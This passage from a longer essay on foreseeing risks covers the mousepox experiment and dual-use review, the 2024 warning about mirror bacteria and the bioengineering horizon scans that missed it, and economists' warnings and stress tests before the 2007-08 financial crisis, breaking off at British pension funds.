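Around 2000, scientists in Australia, where mice are a serious pest, were trying to turn the mousepox virus into an infectious contraceptive. They altered it to provoke an immune reaction that would leave infected mice infertile. A further change, which they hoped would strengthen the reaction, made the virus far more lethal instead. It killed 60% of infected mice from a strain naturally resistant to mousepox, and it also killed vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not endanger people, but it is related to smallpox, and readers soon asked whether someone could use the finding to defeat the smallpox vaccine.

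The scientists had partly foreseen the result. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Case Studies in Dual Use Biological Research*, they had told their reviewers before starting that the virus might suppress the immune system and kill the mice, but thought this unlikely because earlier test mice had resisted mousepox. Ron Jackson, one of the team, also pointed to four earlier papers reporting a similar effect in a related virus. The National Academies agreed that the greater lethality "could have been predicted", and found only the deaths of vaccinated mice somewhat surprising. The lethality is therefore best classed as an underrated risk. The vaccine's failure was more plausibly an unrecognised one, though it followed fairly closely from what specialists already knew.

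Several groups had a chance to consider misuse. A biosafety committee at the scientists' institution reviewed the risks to people and the environment, and a government committee then gave final approval. Jackson says neither raised anything beyond routine containment. After the experiment, the team consulted colleagues and two smallpox experts, who understood what the result meant for biological defence and saw no reason to suppress it. The Australian government checked for a breach of the weapons treaty and found none. The *Journal of Virology* received the paper in July 2000 and published it in February 2001. Its reviewers and editors voiced no concern about misuse.

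The groups mostly gave reasonable answers to the questions in front of them. The virus was unlikely to harm anyone if it escaped, the work was legal, and the science was sound. But before the experiment, no committee was responsible for asking how a hostile reader might use the result. An expert group tends to find the risks covered by the question it sets itself or is given. More experts on a biosafety committee would probably not have helped much if they too had been asked only about escape.

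### The dual-use report of 2004

Later in 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax to American senators and journalists, infecting 22 people and killing five. *Dual-use decision making* says the mousepox paper and these letters drew policymakers' attention to the "dual-use dilemma", in which the same research can serve good or hostile ends. The US National Research Council set up a committee, which reported in 2004.

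The committee defended the decision to publish the mousepox paper, partly because other scientists could then work on treatments. It mainly criticised the existing guidelines, including those descended from Asilomar. These might protect laboratory workers and their surroundings from dangerous organisms, but they did not address deliberate misuse, which the organisers at Asilomar had set aside almost three decades earlier. No national or international body had the authority to assess the risk of misuse before an experiment began.

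The National Academies proposed that the NIH's network of about 400 biosafety committees add a question to their reviews. Scientists would state on their application forms whether a project fell into one of seven classes of concern, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more virulent. The committees would refer difficult cases to a higher level. The report also recommended a national advisory board to update the list of classes.

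This might have caught half of the mousepox problem. The scientists had mentioned a more lethal virus in their proposal, so they could have ticked the box for virulence. But they did not expect the virus to overcome vaccination, and scientists cannot declare a result they do not expect. The committee also considered only microbial threats and tried to avoid improbable scenarios, though it acknowledged that the list would need to grow.

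Scientists were slow to take up even this narrower question. In *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern*, Imperiale and Casadevall (2015) say that scientists largely ignored dual use until a dispute broke out over papers on making H5N1 bird flu more transmissible. They add that the debate largely shifted from deliberate misuse to laboratory safety over the decade after the 2004 report.

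## The warning about mirror bacteria, 2019 to 2026

A mirror bacterium would be a living cell whose molecules are all mirror images of those in ordinary cells. Nobody has made one. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like left and right hands, a property called chirality. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. In theory, a cell with every molecule reversed would work just as well, because its parts would still fit one another. But they would interact poorly with the molecules of other organisms, and in December 2024 a group of scientists warned that this could make such a cell extremely dangerous.

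The danger comes from the way bodies recognise germs. Immune sensors latch on to molecules of a particular shape. Two of the scientists, writing in Think Global Health, compare a mirror molecule to a left hand being put into a right-handed glove. The immune system also cuts up an invader's proteins to help it produce antibodies. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) cites experiments showing that mirror proteins resist this cutting and do not reliably trigger antibodies. Ordinary bacteria regularly slip through the skin and gut, and the immune system normally clears them. If it failed to detect mirror bacteria, they might keep multiplying until they killed their host. They might also spread through soil and water, because the viruses that attack ordinary bacteria could not infect them and amoebae might be unable to digest them.

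### From passing remarks to a funded inquiry

Scientists had mentioned the danger decades earlier. Smith (2025), in *Opening remarks*, quotes two passages about it, neither of which mentions people falling ill. The first, from a letter that *Science* published in 1992, said that mirror life "would have built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" and urged its makers to think about this before they started. The second, from a 2010 WIRED article, said that mirror life would have no predators or diseases and that its creators "would have to keep an eye on that".

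Despite these remarks, the US National Science Foundation awarded $4 million in 2019 to a team that wanted to "design, construct and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells" (Ireland, 2026, *Danger in the mirror*). Chinese and European funders supported related work.

In the same year, Open Philanthropy, which funds research on threats to humanity, began paying Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to study biosecurity questions, including this one. Esvelt had pioneered the use of gene editing for gene drives in 2013 and then urged caution in using them. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes) reports that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life. The New York Times (2024) gives Esvelt more of the credit, reporting that he had vaguely wondered about the risk before and took his concerns to Open Philanthropy.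 Both accounts could be true if the group raised the question and Esvelt reported back that he was worried.

Esvelt became more worried as he read about how fast microbes grow, how predators keep them in check and how immune systems work. He was not an expert in all these fields, so he started calling people who were. In February 2022, at a restaurant outside Washington, he described the problem to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Esvelt hoped to hear that he had missed something, but Relman was troubled too.

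Open Philanthropy's staff then brought synthetic biologists who were working towards mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists. By 2024 the chemist Jack Szostak and the synthetic biologist John Glass were co-chairing a working group of 38. Its members spent weeks searching the scientific literature for evidence against the idea. The evolutionary biologist Vaughn Cooper told The New York Times that they had all done their best to "shoot it down" and had failed.

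On 12 December 2024, a group of scientists published a warning about mirror bacteria in *Science*, along with a 299-page technical report. They said they could not rule out that the bacteria would cause lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

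### Why the inquiry needed several fields

The argument has several steps, and no single field could check all of them. Synthetic biologists could judge whether anyone could build a mirror bacterium, and roughly when. Immunologists could judge whether the human body would detect it. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist, concluded that essentially no plant could. Ecologists and evolutionary biologists could consider what it would feed on, which predators would eat it, and how it might change as it spread. If any step were wrong, the danger could be much smaller. For example, if mirror bacteria starved outside the laboratory, it would hardly matter that predators couldn't detect them.

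Chemists and synthetic biologists already knew one of the most important facts, that mirror molecules last a long time in the body and provoke little immune reaction. They saw this as an advantage because it could make drugs last longer. The same property could be dangerous in an organism that multiplies, but drug designers have little reason to think about how bodies clear infections.

Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, had been working on mirror cells. She told The New York Times that the idea was "inherently incredibly cool" and that a mirror cell would amount to "a second tree of life". She and her colleagues gave up the work after the discussions with scientists in other fields. The Scientist's *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth* says that enthusiasm faded more widely as synthetic biologists talked to scientists outside their field. The discussion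 felt like science fiction to Jones at first, and he needed time to take it seriously.

The support of people who had wanted to build mirror cells is fairly strong evidence for the warning, since they were arguing against their own projects. Adamala and colleagues also say that most of their group were sceptical at first, but they do not say how many people they consulted and failed to persuade. The group's change of mind is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, because specialists who remained sceptical would have had no reason to sign.

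This inquiry was a slow and narrow way of finding risks. It took about five years from the first funding to publication, and it examined a single danger that somebody had already thought to ask about. But it gave Esvelt time to learn several fields well enough to see how their findings fitted together, and then to look for people who could prove him wrong. Nobody can yet say how often such inquiries succeed, because that would require a list of the other suspicions that Open Philanthropy and similar funders have paid people to investigate, including the ones that came to nothing.

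### What the bioengineering scans listed

Two formal scans covered the same field while the risk was still obscure. Both used a Delphi-style procedure like that of the conservation scans. For *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering* (Wintle, Boehm and colleagues, 2017), 27 participants cut 70 issues to 20. For *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* (Kemp, Adam and colleagues, 2020), 38 participants cut 83 issues to 41 and then to 20. The second scan's final workshop took place in October 2019, the year Open Philanthropy began funding Esvelt.

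Mirror organisms appear on neither final list. None of the 38 scientists who signed the 2024 warning was an author of either scan.

One item on the 2017 list partly anticipated the warning about mirror bacteria. It concerned microbes with an altered genetic code, which would make them harder for viruses to attack. The participants noted that this could lead to "invulnerable microbes that could grow unchecked in natural ecosystems". That is much of the ecological argument made about mirror bacteria seven years later. The item does not suggest that such microbes might evade immune systems.

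Wintle and colleagues also explain that they excluded some issues as too improbable, too scientifically challenging or too far off. Their first example is xenobiology, the attempt to make organisms with a chemistry unlike any in nature. Mirror life would normally fall under that heading, though they mention the subject only in passing. They acknowledge that these same qualities can make an issue a good subject for a horizon scan, and suggest a separate process to examine such issues. Esvelt's inquiry, which began about two years later, was in effect such a process.

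The organisers of the 2020 scan tried to counter this caution by secretly asking two participants to propose more speculative issues. Six of their nine proposals reached the shortlist, a much higher rate than for other proposals. But on average 68% of participants had already heard of the issues these two proposed, compared with 70% for all issues. Under the conservation scans' 55% rule, the average issue in this scan would have been too well known to discuss. The final list did include a concern that philanthropists were shaping the life sciences research agenda, along with the observation that they could support more exotic work than governments usually fund.

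The scoring could easily have removed mirror bacteria if anyone had proposed them. Participants gave each issue a single score that combined plausibility, novelty and impact. Mirror bacteria would do well on novelty and impact, but a participant with no background in immunology or mirror chemistry would have to guess at plausibility and might sensibly guess low. The organisers then expressed each score as a number of standard deviations above or below that participant's own average, and took the mean across the group. Suppose that 2 of 27 participants understand the danger and score it 2.5 above their average, while the other 25 score it 0.5 below theirs:

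(2 × 2.5 − 25 × 0.5) / 27 ≈ −0.28

The issue ends up with a below-average score, and only about half of the issues went forward to the workshop. Kemp and colleagues considered scoring the three criteria separately and collecting estimates of uncertainty. They decided that separate scores would add work for little benefit, and that experts are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. But separate scores would at least have shown the organisers which issues looked both enormous and hard to judge.

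Discussion can raise the ranking of an issue that scores poorly at first. In the 2020 scan, 11 of the final 20 issues had been outside the top 20 after the first round of scoring. But only issues that reached the workshop could benefit, and participants discussed each one for about ten minutes. That is probably too little time to assess an argument that a group of specialists spent weeks trying to refute.

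It is also possible that nobody proposed mirror bacteria, in which case the scoring did not exclude them. Readers cannot tell from the final lists, but Kemp and colleagues put their anonymised score sheets online, so anyone can check for 2020.

The scans have a reasonable defence, because they were meant to survey a whole field over a limited period. The 2017 participants looked ahead as far as about 2036. The 2024 group thought mirror bacteria might be possible between about 2034 and 2054, mostly after the period the 2017 scan covered. The scanners did better on nearer developments. In 2017 they listed adaptable "platform" technologies for responding to pandemics, and by May 2020 developers were testing COVID-19 vaccine candidates based on such platforms. However, the 2017 participants had put these technologies in the group they considered most relevant after more than ten years.

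The annual conservation scan did not include mirror biomolecules until its 2026 list, which the panel chose nine months after the warning in *Science*. Sutherland and colleagues describe the possible medical benefits and the danger of mirror cells, and note that some scientists oppose limits on research. Their scan may have helped bring the warning to conservationists, but the panel did not discover the risk.

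### Objections and replies

Some scientists think the danger is too remote to worry about. In *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026), one of several experts answered "Not at all", because nobody has come close to making mirror life. Richard Robinson, a materials scientist at Cornell University, pointed out that a mirror bacterium would need a complete parallel set of enzymes, genetic material, membranes and metabolism, all working together.

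The people who issued the warning agree that mirror bacteria are a long way off. *Mirror life* (2025), a set of National Academies slides, puts them 15 to 30 years away by default, and more than ten years away even with an effort costing $500 million to $1 billion. The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether to act this early. One advantage of acting early is that few people have to give anything up, because hardly anyone had been trying to build a mirror cell.

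The immune argument is more open to challenge, because nobody has tested it on anything like a whole mirror cell. Ireland reports an objection about glycans, the sugar chains that help immune systems distinguish the body's own cells from foreign ones. Glycans vary in handedness between species, so immune systems may be better prepared for mirror versions than the warning assumes. Adamala and colleagues cite experiments on cutting and antibodies, but these concern mirror proteins rather than glycans, so they do not answer the objection.

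The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) reports that participants at a workshop in September 2025 found a "wide range of opinion" about how immune systems would respond. Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that checking this was the next big task for scientists and should not be hard. The experiments he has in mind would not bring anyone closer to building a mirror organism.

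Mirror bacteria might also fare badly in the wild, where much of the food has the wrong handedness for them. The 2024 group replies that some nutrients have no handedness, and that slower reproduction might not matter if predators and viruses killed hardly any of the bacteria. This is plausible, but it depends on how the birth rate compares with the death rate, and nobody has measured either. Participants at the workshop asked whether mirror organisms could survive in natural environments, and one said that significant evidence for assessing the threat was lacking.

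Adamala and colleagues admit that their analysis is "necessarily uncertain", but argue that even a mirror bacterium with few hosts and habitats could do irreversible harm, so the people who want to build one should have to show that it is safe. They also reject the kind of biological barrier that scientists at Asilomar relied on in 1975. A laboratory could make mirror bacteria depend on a nutrient that does not exist in nature, but the bacteria might evolve to lose this dependence, or someone might deliberately remove it.

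Other scientists worry about losing useful research. The 2024 group recommended no new restrictions on making mirror proteins and similar molecules for medicine, which removes much of this disagreement. The remaining dispute is over intermediate steps, especially the mirror ribosome, a reversed version of the machinery that makes proteins. It could make mirror drugs easier to produce, but one workshop participant suggested that it might be a red line because it could lead to something that copies itself. Fady would rather nobody made one, though he could accept it if it were never put into a cell.

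The workshop is the most substantial outside examination of the warning so far, but it was not entirely independent. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisers helped write the *Science* paper, asked the National Academies to hold the workshop and supported it. The proceedings record individual opinions, and the participants did not seek a consensus.

### Restraint without a ban

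The warning changed scientists' work fairly quickly. In 2025 two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. At the anniversary meeting at Asilomar that February, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers joined them in signing a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks.

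Voluntary restraint may not be enough, because a single escape could affect everyone. The immunologist Ruslan Medzhitov told AAI (2025), the news service of the American Association of Immunologists, that "everyone needs to agree on how to proceed". Several American funders have said they will not support work aimed at mirror life. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, has only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a global moratorium, but Fady told Ireland in early 2026 that he was disappointed major scientific bodies had not put one in place.

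RAND has used scenarios to test whether existing controls would be adequate. Sana Zakaria, a RAND researcher, told Ireland that many scientists and officials at first thought self-regulation might be sufficient. After hearing the scenarios, many of the experts felt that current controls were inadequate. This is an example of scenario planning changing minds about a known danger, though the account comes from RAND, which ran the exercise.

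Governments have moved more slowly, and the scientists' agreement has not yet become an enforceable international ban. In March 2026 the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board called for a global forum to develop rules and define red lines, according to Ecoticias, an environmental news site. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, urged American policymakers to start work on legislation and treaties because these take so long. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026), which RAND published in November, still puts mirror life perhaps 10 to 30 years away and describes the policy discussion as emerging.

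The possible lead time is unusually long, at roughly 10 to 30 years from the paper in *Science* or roughly 42 to 62 years from the letter of 1992. The letter also shows that some specialists had described part of the risk before 2019, so mirror life was not strictly an unrecognised risk by then. But the people funding and building mirror cells either did not know this or did not think it serious. Esvelt and the working group added a detailed argument that the harm could be enormous.

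The warning cannot be counted as a hit, because the harm has not happened. If everyone heeds it, nobody will find out what a mirror bacterium would have done, and the warning will stay unscorable. Regulators could relax the rules on gene cloning in stages and watch for accidents, but no one could safely test mirror bacteria that way, because the first escape might be irreversible. The experiments that Fady proposes are the best available substitute. If they showed that immune systems recognise mirror molecules well, the warning would look much more like a false alarm. If they showed poor recognition, the case for a ban would be stronger.

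## Warnings and stress tests before the financial crisis of 2007–08

Economists' warnings before the financial crisis of 2007–08 are easier to judge than the warning about mirror bacteria, because the economists published them with dates and the crisis then happened. The new technology was a way for banks to turn loans into securities and sell them to investors around the world. It made borrowing cheaper and was supposed to make the financial system safer. In August 2007 the markets for many of these securities seized up. In September 2008 the investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt, and a deep worldwide recession followed.

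### How loans became securities

Traditionally, a bank that makes a home loan keeps it and bears the loss if the borrower stops paying. In securitisation, the bank pools many loans and sells investors claims on the repayments. Rajan (2005), in *Has Financial Development Made the World Riskier?*, explained that this is attractive because pooling makes it harder for a bank to sell only its worst loans, and because the bank can cut the pool's income into slices, or tranches, that suit different buyers. The junior slice takes the first losses and earns the highest return, while the senior slice loses money only after the slices below it have lost everything.

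In a simple example, a pool holds 100 equal loans, each with a 5% chance of default, and a defaulted loan pays nothing. The junior slice absorbs the first 10 defaults and the middle slice the next 10. The senior slice, which makes up the other 80% of the pool, loses money only if more than 20 loans default. If the defaults are independent, like tosses of a weighted coin, five loans will default on average. The chance of more than 20 defaults is about one in 50 million, so the senior slice looks as safe as almost anything an investor can buy.

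Now suppose that there is a one in ten chance of a slump in house prices. In a slump each loan has a 32% chance of default, and otherwise only 2%. The average is the same as before:

0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%

But a typical slump produces 32 defaults. The junior and middle slices lose everything, and the senior slice loses 12 of its 80 loans, or 15%. The chance that the senior slice loses money has risen from one in 50 million to about one in ten, although the average loan is no riskier.

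Banks also pooled the middle slices of many such deals and sliced the new pool again. The new pool looks extremely safe if the original loans default independently, but if one slump hits every pool at once, nearly all the middle slices fail together, and even the senior slice of the new pool loses almost everything. The safety of these securities depended on how strongly defaults moved together, which is hard to estimate in good years, when few loans default.

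Investors and banks could also trade the risk of default without trading the loan, through credit default swaps, which work much like insurance. Rajan (2005), in *The Greenspan Era*, showed that these swaps grew from about 5% of banks' private lending in 2001 to over 30% in 2004. In 2007, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, wrote in its *77th Annual Report* that "we do not know" who held these risks. Buyers included small banks, pension funds, insurers, hedge funds and even individuals. High credit ratings had encouraged them, but the ratings reflected only the average loss an investor should expect, not how likely an extreme loss was.

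### Two warnings at Jackson Hole

In August 2003, Claudio Borio and William White of the BIS spoke at the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's annual conference for central bankers and economists in Jackson Hole, Wyoming. In *Whither monetary and financial stability?*, Borio and White (2004) asked why banking crises had become more common just as central banks were getting inflation under control.

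Borio and White argued that low inflation can hide a dangerous boom. When banks lend freely, share and property prices rise, and owners can then borrow more against their assets. The boom need not push up the price of ordinary goods, so a central bank that watches only near-term inflation may see no reason to raise interest rates. People who trust the central bank to control inflation may also borrow more, because they stop worrying that it will have to cause a recession to bring inflation down. Borio and White gave the United States in the 1920s and Japan in the 1980s as examples. They also noted that lenders' measures of risk tend to look best near the peak of a boom, when the danger is greatest.

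Unlike most people who worry about booms, Borio and White offered a rule that others could check, which Borio had developed with another economist, Philip Lowe. It compares private credit as a share of the economy, and share prices adjusted for inflation, with their long-run trends. It gives a warning when credit is more than 4 percentage points above its trend and share prices are more than 60% above theirs. Applied to 20 industrial countries from 1974 to 1999, the rule predicted 11 of 15 banking crises (73%), with a lead of three to five years. It gave false signals only 1% of the time, or in about 21 of 2,080 country-quarters, which adds up to about five years of false alarms across all 20 countries.

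These figures are probably too good, because Borio and Lowe had tuned the thresholds on the same crises that they then counted. Borio and Mathias Drehmann ran a fairer test, on later data, in *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009). They found that the indicators had been "fairly successful" in signalling trouble in several banking systems, including the American one. This is evidence for the method, though they had also added property prices to the indicators after a housing crash.

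Other models of this kind have had far more false alarms. *Banking crises and recessions*, a Bank of England paper, reports that up to 90% of the banking crises its model predicted for 1981 to 2005 did not happen. The model did much better after 2005, but the paper attributes this partly to how unusual those years were. When crises are common, a smaller share of any model's alarms will be false.

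Borio and White said much less about the new securities. They wrote that the new instruments had "no doubt" made the financial system more resilient to outside shocks, because they spread risk more widely at any given moment. But they worried that risk could still build up over time across the whole economy. They saw how a boom could develop and end badly, but they partly shared the officials' mistaken view that securitisation had made the system more resilient. They did not forecast an American mortgage crisis.

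Rajan filled much of this gap on 27 August 2005, at that year's conference, which honoured Alan Greenspan, the retiring chairman of the Federal Reserve. Rajan was then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which monitors its member countries' economies and lends to governments in trouble, but he said he was giving his personal views. He praised Greenspan and the benefits of modern finance, then argued that modern finance had given the people who manage money worse incentives.

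In the 1950s and 1960s, bank managers earned a mostly fixed salary and had little to gain from risk. By 2005, fund managers earned much more when they did well and lost rather little when they did badly. Investors also compared them with their rivals, so a manager could look clever by taking a risk that investors couldn't see. The easiest kind to hide is a tail risk, which pays a little most of the time and on rare occasions causes a huge loss. For example, a fund can sell insurance against a company's default and collect premiums for years before the company fails and the fund has to pay out. Managers also had good reason to copy one another, since they were unlikely to be sacked for a loss that everyone else had made too. Low interest rates strengthened both temptations.

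In the paper behind the talk, Rajan warned that investments which normally move independently can all suddenly fall together, as they did after Russia defaulted on its debt in 1998. This ruins the senior slice in the example of 100 loans. He also doubted that banks could steady the system, because they kept the riskiest part of the loans they sold and had promised to lend to companies that could not raise money elsewhere. If banks made losses and nobody knew which were in trouble, they might stop trusting one another. Then "the inter-bank market could freeze up", he wrote, and a full financial crisis could follow.

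The BIS's *78th Annual Report* describes a "sudden drying-up" of lending between banks in the major currencies by early August 2007. Defaults had risen on American subprime mortgages, which are loans to people with poor credit records. According to the BIS, financial firms wrote down the value of their mortgage securities, and many then had trouble borrowing. Rajan had therefore described the central mechanism of the crisis about two years ahead.

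He did not say where or when a crisis would start. His paper mentions housing only as an example, saying that in a frenzy banks would offer whatever mortgages people wanted, "even if they are risky". He paid more attention to hedge funds, insurers and pension funds than to the senior slices that banks were keeping. He saw only a "greater (albeit still small)" probability of a catastrophic meltdown, and said that nobody would know whether these were serious worries until something had tested the system.

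### How the authorities answered

Donald Kohn, a governor of the Federal Reserve, replied to Rajan the same morning. *Comments on Raghuram G. Rajan's Paper* (Kohn, 2005) defended what he called the Greenspan doctrine, the belief that new financial instruments let institutions spread and manage risk, and so help the economy absorb shocks. Kohn accepted that some investors might well be taking more risk, but he argued that this need not make a collapse of the whole system more likely, and he thought Rajan had conflated the two questions.

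Kohn could point to twenty years of unusually steady output and inflation. Banks had gone on lending even when share prices fell steeply between 2001 and 2003 and defaults rose. Japan, which had the worst financial troubles of any rich country in the previous fifteen years, had kept the old bank-based system that Rajan thought safer. Kohn also argued that most fund managers worked for institutions with reputations to protect, which would not want them to gamble for short-term gain, and that any rules on their pay would be easy to evade.

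Twenty calm years are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. If a meltdown has a 2% chance of happening each year, the chance of avoiding one for twenty years is about 67% (0.98²⁰), so calm is likely whether or not the risk exists. Rajan had made a version of this point in his talk, adding that a shock to share prices might do less damage than a shock to credit. The slump of 2001–03 had mainly tested the system against falling shares. Kohn accepted that people might overestimate the economy's stability, but he did not think this justified new rules.

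Another listener, the former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, called Rajan "misguided", according to Salon's *Yet another doomsayer gets his day in the sun* (2009). Greenspan had told Congress earlier in 2005, in testimony that Katz quotes, that a fall in house prices "likely would not have substantial macroeconomic implications", partly because securitisation made it less likely that lending would break down. This prediction, which was more specific than any that Rajan made, was wrong.

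The IMF largely agreed with Greenspan. In April 2006 its *Global Financial Stability Report* said that spreading credit risk among many investors had made the financial system more resilient. A year later IMF economists still expected strong world growth in 2007 and 2008. According to VoxEU's *IMF's psychodrama*, the Fund's internal evaluators later found that the IMF had echoed the Federal Reserve's views on the United States and supported its light regulation. They also found that it had expected no wider effects even after house prices began to fall.

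The IMF Independent Evaluation Office's *IMF Performance in the Run-Up to the Financial and Economic Crisis* (2011) covers the Fund's monitoring from 2004 to 2007. It blames the Fund's failure to see the crisis coming on "a high degree of groupthink, intellectual capture", a belief that large rich countries were unlikely to have a major crisis, and incomplete methods of analysis. According to a press account of the evaluation, reproduced in Tax Research UK's blog post *Neoliberal groupthink meant the IMF didn't see the crisis coming* (2011), the IMF's management was still confident in the summer of 2008, before Lehman failed that September, that the United States had "avoided a hard landing".

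The IMF's managing director, Dominique Strauss-Kahn, called it a "humbling fact" that the Fund had not warned of the crisis early or clearly enough, according to Institutional Investor's *Financial Crisis Post-Mortem*. The IMF staff's response (IMF, 2011) listed several reforms, including compulsory checks on the stability of the most important financial centres. The staff thought it would be harder to make sure the new work led to frank discussion, "at least in private".

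A shortage of warnings was not the IMF's main problem. Its chief economist had described how a crisis might unfold. The BIS had been making its case for years, and in 2007 its board of directors included Ben Bernanke, chairman of the Federal Reserve, and Mervyn King, governor of the Bank of England. Kohn was Bernanke's deputy on that board. By 2005 the people with the power to act had heard the argument, so the danger was known, at least in outline, but underrated.

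On a visit to the London School of Economics in November 2008, Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had noticed the crisis coming. The British Academy, the national academy for the humanities and social sciences, held a meeting on the question, and in July 2009 the economist Tim Besley and the historian Peter Hennessy replied to her by letter. They said that many people had foreseen a crisis, and mentioned the repeated concerns of the Bank for International Settlements, but that nobody had foreseen its exact form, timing and ferocity. They chiefly blamed "a failure of the collective imagination of many bright people" to understand the risks to the system as a whole.

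Blaming a lack of imagination seems only half right, because Rajan had imagined a freeze in lending between banks and explained it to a room full of central bankers. Besley and Hennessy's other explanation is more convincing. They wrote that people were mostly doing their own jobs properly, and often well, but nobody was in charge of the system as a whole. In the mousepox case, too, no committee was in charge of the risk of misuse.

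### Were the warners skilled or lucky?

Thousands of economists comment on the future, and some of them are always gloomy. Suppose that 1,000 of them make public statements about finance, and that each has a 2% chance in any year of predicting a crisis for no good reason. Over the five years from 2003 to 2007, about 96 would predict one at least once. After the crisis, journalists would write about the foresight of these 96. Salon joked in 2009 that Rajan was the latest entry in the "Great Book of Economic Doomsayers Who Were Proved Right", but nobody was keeping a similar record of the doomsayers who were proved wrong.

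A probability score doesn't help much in judging Rajan's warning. He called the chance of a meltdown small and gave no number. If he meant 5%, his Brier score would be 0.90, where 1 is the worst possible. A complacent colleague who thought 1% would score 0.98. Both scores are very poor, and one event is not enough to tell which of them had the better judgement. That would take a long series of forecasts about rare disasters, which hardly any economist has produced.

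The details of the warnings are more useful evidence. A general pessimist would have no particular reason to predict that banks would stop lending to one another because they couldn't tell which of them had made the losses. Rajan inferred this from how managers were paid and how banks had changed their business, and this prediction, the most distinctive step in his argument, came true. Luck is therefore a poor explanation for his warning, although his success does not show that he would be right about the next crisis.

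Borio's case rests on the rule he published in advance. It was specific and used data anyone could obtain, and he later checked it on a new crisis. An outside check would be more convincing than one he helped carry out, but his record is still better than most forecasters'.

The BIS's last report before the crisis deserves less credit, even though it was the best timed. It came out on 24 June 2007, about six weeks before the interbank market froze. *BIS warns of Great Depression dangers from credit spree* (Evans-Pritchard, 2007), in the *Daily Telegraph*, presented it as a warning of a 1930s-style slump. The BIS did point out that virtually nobody foresaw the Great Depression, and said that extreme events might cost much more than people supposed. It also suggested that banks might be left holding "a warehouse of depreciating assets".

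But in the same report, the BIS also described the big banks as seeming "very well capitalised", and judged in its overview that financial firms were "well placed to withstand the likely sources of strain over the near term". Its four sets of concerns also included inflation and a sudden fall in the dollar, and it said that these could combine into "a thousand stories" but not a prediction. The dollar rose during the panic of late 2008. A partial match with so broad a list is weak evidence of foresight, as with Shell's six scenarios. The BIS admitted a year later that the force and speed of the events of August 2007 had surprised virtually everyone.

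The lead time was therefore about four years for Borio and White's general argument, two years for Rajan's mechanism and six weeks for the BIS's final report. Six weeks might have helped a bank that wanted to sell its mortgage securities, but it was far too short for new regulation. Two years might have been enough for some of the modest steps Rajan proposed, such as making fund managers keep perhaps a tenth of their pay in the funds they ran until a year after they left.

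### Stress tests that found no problem

Rajan also suggested that supervisors should require stress tests of how each institution would cope if markets moved or different investments began to fall together. Several stress tests before the crisis reassured people, although putting a number on a general worry ought to make it harder to ignore. In April 2007 the IMF's *Global Financial Stability Report* cited investment banks' tests of subprime securities, according to which most investors would escape losses even if US house prices fell nationwide by more than they ever had.

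The American government required one such test of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge companies that buy mortgages and guarantee securities made from them. In 1992 Congress ordered their regulator to design the test, and the regulator enforced it from 2002. The companies had to hold enough capital to survive ten years of bad house prices and large changes in interest rates. They still met this requirement in early 2008, but that September the government took control of both, and it eventually put about $187 billion into them.

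In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), the economists Scott Frame, Kristopher Gerardi and Paul Willen rebuilt the part of the model that covered ordinary 30-year fixed-rate mortgages and found two separate faults. The regulator had assumed too mild a fall in house prices, and it had never updated the equations that estimated defaults from falling prices, although they were based on older loans and lending had since changed a great deal. Each fault led the regulator to underestimate the losses substantially.

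The second fault, which is easier to overlook, was that the model assumed borrowers would behave as they had in the past. Critics of a stress test usually argue about whether the scenario was severe enough, but with this assumption even a regulator who had predicted the path of house prices perfectly would have been too optimistic. In the example of 100 loans, the regulator would predict the slump correctly but expect 15% of the loans to default instead of 32%, so the senior slice would appear to survive.

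In August 2008 IMF staff completed an update on Iceland's financial system, reporting that the banks' financial indicators were above the regulatory minimum and that stress tests suggested the system was resilient. In early October the country's three largest banks all collapsed within a few days. Their combined assets were roughly ten times the size of Iceland's economy, and they depended heavily on foreign lenders, who refused to renew their loans after Lehman's failure. Iceland's central bank had far too little foreign currency to replace those loans.

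A capital test estimates how much a bank would lose if its loans and investments fell in value. A bank can pass this test and still run out of cash. Rajan's 2005 account of a freeze was about cash at least as much as losses, so anyone designing a test could have used the idea. The Icelandic result is the more worrying of the two because the freeze had begun a year earlier. The tests would have been accurate only if foreign lenders had kept lending, and whether they would was the most important question about Iceland's banks that August.

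### The British pension funds of 2022

After the crisis, regulators made stress tests much larger and more frequent, and began to apply them outside banking. Britain's pension funds are a good case for judging whether this helped, because the Bank of England had looked at the funds' weakness four years before it caused trouble.

A pension fund has to make payments for decades. When interest rates fall, it must set aside more money today to cover them. Many British funds protected themselves against this with a strategy called liability-driven investment. They held long-term government bonds (gilts), which gain value when interest rates fall. They bought many of these gilts with borrowed money, or used derivatives with the same effect, so that they had money left for other investments.

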